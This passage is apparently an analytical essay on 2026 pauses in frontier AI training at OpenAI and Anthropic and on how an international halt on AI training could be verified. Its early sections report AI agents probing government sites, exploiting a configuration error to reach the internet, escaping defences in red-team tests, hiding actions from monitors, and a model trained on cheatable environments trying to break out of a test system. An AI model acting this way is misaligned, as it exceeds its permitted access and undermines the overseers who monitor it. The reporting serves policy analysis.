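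OpenAI paused again in September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later gave a different trigger, a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started around September 20, several days before OpenAI announced it, which supports the later account.

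Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, which the company says it fixed. It did not announce the restart until October 23. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

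### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also discovered in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and for several weeks it paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them). By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

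Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about faulty environments. When its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tried to break out of a simulated test system and attack other systems. In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. The freeze does not seem to have stopped the training itself.

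On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a new model, from November to January. The delay was meant to help the company protect its model weights better and improve *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees were moving to safety-related projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

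| Company | What stopped | For how long | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by August 31; the rest is unclear |
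| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still delayed |

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. But he said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

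Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. This is largely right. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26, which told investors that the company had put off pretraining "for more than a month". As the post acknowledges, companies can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus. The post also notes that Anthropic released improved models on November 9, so the delay did not stop it from selling new products.

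Even so, the pauses probably set the companies back against their competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI faced this pressure in September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, viewed the August pause favourably. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of stopping for a fixed period. That makes sense technically, but a company that sets its own standards can also decide that it has met them.

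### Whether the pauses covered military models

Neither company has said publicly whether any of these pauses covered models supplied to military or intelligence users.

The companies' statements suggest that models already in use were unaffected. OpenAI's measures applied to training, evaluations and internal use, and Anthropic's pretraining delay did not change the availability of its current models. Copies on isolated networks would have kept running in any case. An interruption in September would have been very inconvenient for the Pentagon, which was still replacing Claude on those networks.

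The effect on new military versions is harder to guess. OpenAI's September pause could have delayed fine-tuning for the Pentagon if that work used its most capable models in the same research systems. Anthropic's restrictions might have given some agencies an advantage over the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the *general* release of new advanced models, so it could still supply selected customers, as it did with Mythos in the spring. But there is no public evidence that it gave an agency any of the withheld models.

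The companies had a commercial reason to avoid interrupting government work. Tucker reported in August, after the Hugging Face attack, that they were proposing ways to keep receiving federal contracts. The report does not show what they did with military models during the pauses.

### The administration's reasons for not slowing down

President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers. But he thinks fears of AI are overblown. Soon afterwards he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", since it was ahead of China "by a lot" and should stay ahead.

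Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the military argument more directly in his AI strategy of January 2026, where he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. On this view, a military that waits for safer models may face an enemy that is already using AI.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he wants the government to block the training of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved too. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and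 limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

The longer a pause lasts, the more it endangers the American lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week stop by every American developer would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A year's halt in the United States alone could eliminate it. The administration's objection is therefore strong against a long halt that China does not join, but weaker against a pause like Anthropic's. A pause spent protecting the weights could even help preserve the lead.

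### Who controlled the sites and who could check

The Soviet government controlled both the weapons sites and the people who worked there, so it could have obeyed the treaty at any time. Instead, it violated the treaty for 15 years without outsiders discovering Biopreparat. Of the three cases, this one most resembles a secret government AI programme, such as a national project at classified sites. It is a poorer guide to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose researchers can resign and join a competitor or talk to a journalist at much less personal risk than Pasechnik took.

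NIH did not own the laboratories affected by its pause, but it had application forms, progress reports and the power to withhold the next payment. These let it track the work it funded in the United States reasonably well. It could track work in Wuhan less well, because it relied on another organisation's reports, and it had no such way to track research that others funded. A government that tried to stop AI training through its contracts would also be unable to track work it did not fund, which would be a much larger share of the total than in virus research.

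In 2026 the companies controlled the research and could stop it within days, without moving any chips or people, but outsiders mostly had to take their word that they had stopped. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, which may make later pauses easier to check. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. For now, an outside group can at most confirm what one company is doing, not whether a competitor or a foreign government is using the pause to catch up. Checking that would require inspection methods nobody has yet tried on AI.

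The companies' pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop frontier training and resume it without collapsing, but weak evidence about a lasting halt, because they ended when the company was satisfied and everyone involved expected to resume work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic says it still believes the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". No such mechanism existed by early December.

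The exemptions from the virus pause may be the part of these cases most likely to recur. The US government allowed its agencies to continue work they considered urgent for national security, and almost half of the affected NIH projects eventually got some kind of exemption. A government that ordered an AI halt would face similar pressure to exempt its own military. The work would then continue at classified sites, where outsiders would find it hardest to judge whether the exemption was justified.

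## Detecting a secret AI programme under an international halt

Some AI laws already exempt military systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private companies (Article 2(3)). A system that also has civilian uses still falls under the Act, so OpenAI can't avoid it by selling ChatGPT to an army. But a company that built a system only for a defence ministry would have no duties under the Act. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report incidents, but only if they put the models on the EU market, which a developer working only for a military might never do.

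The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities comply with international law.

Neither law limits the size of the models anyone may train, so removing their military exclusions would not produce a halt. But a halt with the same exclusions would let militaries keep training models openly. A halt that covered militaries would need some way to check that they complied.

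### A draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of an agreement for such a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Their draft has no military exemption.

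The proposal by Scher and colleagues would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations involved, measured in FLOP. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

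Inspectors can't enforce such limits without knowing where the chips are. Each country would therefore have 120 days to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. An appendix gives a slower timetable, in which the authorities find sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day but need about two years to find the smallest ones.

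The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Any member country could request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. If the council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

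Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The system might then work well against a third country but not between the two countries with the most chips. Blocking an inspection would still be risky, because the draft lets a country with credible evidence of a violation respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes.

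### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a halt into three tasks: supervising the chips that countries declare, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

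Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Sales records also don't show where chips go when a buyer secretly resells them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

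Satellites can search for hidden sites without anyone's permission. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four that drew less. Koopmanschap and Barten think cooling equipment explains the difference. A hall with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building of its size. A hall with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

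Clymer's result is encouraging, but it rests on one analysis of sites that were not deliberately concealed, and a cheating state would try to disguise its own. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that training on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is possible in principle, but that the constant repairs would be extremely difficult. A mine would be easier to use, and a building that looks like an ordinary factory would be easier still, because its deliveries and staff would not seem unusual.

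Thermal images and electricity records can help reveal a secret AI site because AI chips use a lot of power and turn it into heat. But a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Foreign investigators would also need the electricity company's records, which a cheating government could falsify. A site with its own generators might not appear in them.

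Once inside a building, inspectors can tell immediately whether it is a data centre, but first they have to choose the right building. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. China has far more smelters than the draft's yearly quota of 20 challenge inspections would cover.

### Watching the chips and the people

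Devices on or near the chips could show inspectors what a declared data centre is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training from the physical effects of the computation, without access to the model or its data. The program was highly accurate in a study that also tried 20 types of evasion. But a state might tamper with the equipment that reports these signals, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. Such devices would also be useless at a hidden site, because nobody would install them there.

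A secret programme needs skilled people, some of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies could look for signs that many of them had disappeared from their usual jobs. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Even so, few people may take the risk of reporting in a country that watches its citizens closely, as Biopreparat's long secrecy suggests.

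*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more valuable because AI will flood other sources of information with falsehoods and noise. But security services may also use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which could make human sources harder to meet.

Researchers usually propose combining methods because each has gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that greater access, such as visits to data centres, could often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) arranges the methods in six layers, some relying on the chips, others on equipment outside the chips, and others on people. A state that defeats one layer may still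 be caught by another, but only if the layers have different weaknesses.

### A worked example

The size of a hidden site depends on the model its owner wants to train. 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day, but a state that risked breaking a halt would presumably want a much more capable model than that. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much.

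The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of training speed and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of power. The times for 10²⁷ FLOP come from simple multiplication.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 32 years |
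| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 4 months | 320 years |

A large state could afford to build a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $4 billion at the New Carlisle data centre's cost per megawatt. The site would have about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's computing power. A determined government could probably get the chips, since they would amount to 15 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China.

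Chip records, satellite images, electricity records and human sources might each reveal the site. Nobody has published how often each method misses a site that a state is trying to hide. If each missed half the time, and they failed independently, the chance that all four would miss the site would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A government considering whether to cheat would then expect about a 94 percent chance of being caught.

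The failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because a state that is good at deceiving one method is probably good at deceiving the others. It may control the electricity company, the building permits and the staff's phones. Suppose that half of the states that cheat are skilled and half are careless, and that each method misses 80 percent of the skilled states' sites and 20 percent of the careless states' sites. On average, each method still misses half of all sites. But a skilled state has a 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, chance of escaping all four methods, while a careless one almost never does. The average chance of escape is about 21 percent, more than three times the earlier figure.

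A fifth method that also works less well against a state skilled at hiding sites would reduce the chance that every method misses a site only to 16 percent. A fifth method that missed half of the sites regardless of the state's skill would reduce it to 10 percent. Inspectors therefore gain more from evidence that the suspected state cannot influence, such as a foreign chip maker's records, than from more documents supplied by its officials.

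The percentages would change with different assumptions, and they cover only one round of searching. Investigators would have more chances to find a site that operated for years. But a single 10²⁷ run would take only four months, so they might not find the building until after the model was finished.

### When the site is not hidden

The calculation does not apply to a military data centre that everyone knows about, such as the SCIF-accredited ones the Pentagon wants to build. Foreign governments could see the building but could not tell whether its computers were training a new model or running an old one.

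Scher and colleagues recognise that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Article VII of the draft agreement would allow more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This might make the agreement easier to accept, but it relies on the least developed technology. Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors where that technology is missing, but sensitive sites are the most likely to keep inspectors out.

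If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Outsiders could check this reasonably well, because an idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat. But a military that had to switch off its chips would lose the models it uses for intelligence and planning, so the United States or China would be tempted to veto the decision, as the draft allows.

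Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. Training needs faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables, seal them and leave without seeing any secret data. The military could keep using its existing models but would find it hard to train new ones. Someone would still have to check the seals, and the restriction would become less effective if developers learned to train over slow connections.

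### Managed access in chemical and nuclear inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to request a challenge inspection at any site in another member country, including a military base. The host cannot refuse, but it can use *managed access* to limit what the inspectors see. For example, it can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It then has to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

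The convention's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The AI draft's rule is much weaker, since the United States or China could stop an inspection alone. The draft is stricter about time, giving the host 24 hours, while the convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A strong right to inspect may not deter anyone if governments are reluctant to use it.

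Managed access is also better suited to chemicals than to computing. Inspectors can test a sample for a banned nerve agent without learning much else about the factory. In a data centre, the computation they need to check is also what the operator wants to keep secret, so logging off the computers would hide the evidence. Chips also look the same after a training run as before it, whereas chemicals can leave traces for a long time.

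The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar arrangement under its Additional Protocol of 1997. A country can ask for managed access to protect sensitive information, but the agency must still be able to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material. The United States accepted the protocol with an exception for activities of direct national security significance. The United States and China, the two countries that would most need inspecting in an AI halt, are among the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. All five accept IAEA inspections voluntarily and keep their weapons programmes out of them.

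Even countries without this privilege have refused inspectors access. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced a month later that it would leave the treaty. In early 2012 the agency asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military base. Iran did not let it in until September 2015, after satellite images had shown extensive changes to the site. In both cases the inspectors knew where to look. Delay would be even more useful to the owner of a data centre, who could hide the evidence just by deleting some files and loading an older model.

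The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are more encouraging. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could keep inspectors outside a missile factory on the other's territory for up to 13 years. The inspectors weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles coming out, but could not enter the factory. Under a 1991 treaty, inspectors visited missile bases and counted warheads, which stayed covered. Both militaries accepted this because each got the same access to the other.

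Inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could count the chips going in and measure the power supply. This would show how much AI training the military could do, but not whether it was doing any. If the two sides also agreed to cap the number of chips each military holds, the remaining uncertainty might be tolerable.

### The sceptics' objections

Better training methods might make a halt harder to verify each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. A site with 3,700 chips would be smaller than any that Clymer's program reliably detected.

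The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban, including some meant to find covert projects. But research is easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret effort, but accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be much harder to find.

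Sceptics also point to the chips that already exist. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–China deal called Plan A, under which both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres open to the other's auditors. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, enough for three hidden sites like the one in the example if a single state had them all. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group still has substantial uncertainty.

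Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A, reply that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is a good answer if supervised development continues, as it would under that plan. Under a complete halt, no open project would advance, so even a slow covert one could eventually take the lead. Supporters of a halt can reply that chips eventually fail, and that the covert project could not easily replace them if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. The danger from existing stocks would then be greatest in the first few years.

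A state could also skip the most expensive stage of training by starting with a stolen model. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study which warned that thieves could take models even from the most advanced data centres then under construction. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s in a shipping container could reach the draft's limit on further training in 12 days. It is uncertain whether that much further training would make a model much more dangerous. Better security would make theft harder, but it would not help if a military already had its own copy, as Los Alamos does with o3.

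Scher and colleagues propose starting the halt before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to supervise how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive. But this proposal doesn't solve the problem if governments agree to a halt only after they have seen a dangerous model.

The objections are therefore weakest against a halt of a year or two that aims to stop the largest training runs. Developers would have little time to find ways to train with less computing power, and a site big enough for those runs would be difficult to hide. A halt lasting decades would depend much more on the research ban, which is the hardest part to check.

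### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither government has publicly accepted any of these inspections. Their officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

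The US and Chinese governments discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the US government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). In earlier talks, the two sides had considered a system for warning each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

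Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters, reported that the next round of talks would be in November. The talks were still due on November 17. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

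The announced terms do not include chip declarations, inspections or limits on training. Either government could warn the other about an accident without revealing where it trains its models. Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the measures governments could take immediately, well before any limits. A hotline would at least let one side ask about a suspicious building, but the other would not have to answer honestly or let anyone in.

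Unofficial talks between experts may do more to prepare for verification. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, who said that years of such talks made the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons possible. Experts could try out ways to seal a cable or count chips without committing their governments to anything. But the nuclear agreement was easier to reach because neither side had to let the other check its compliance.
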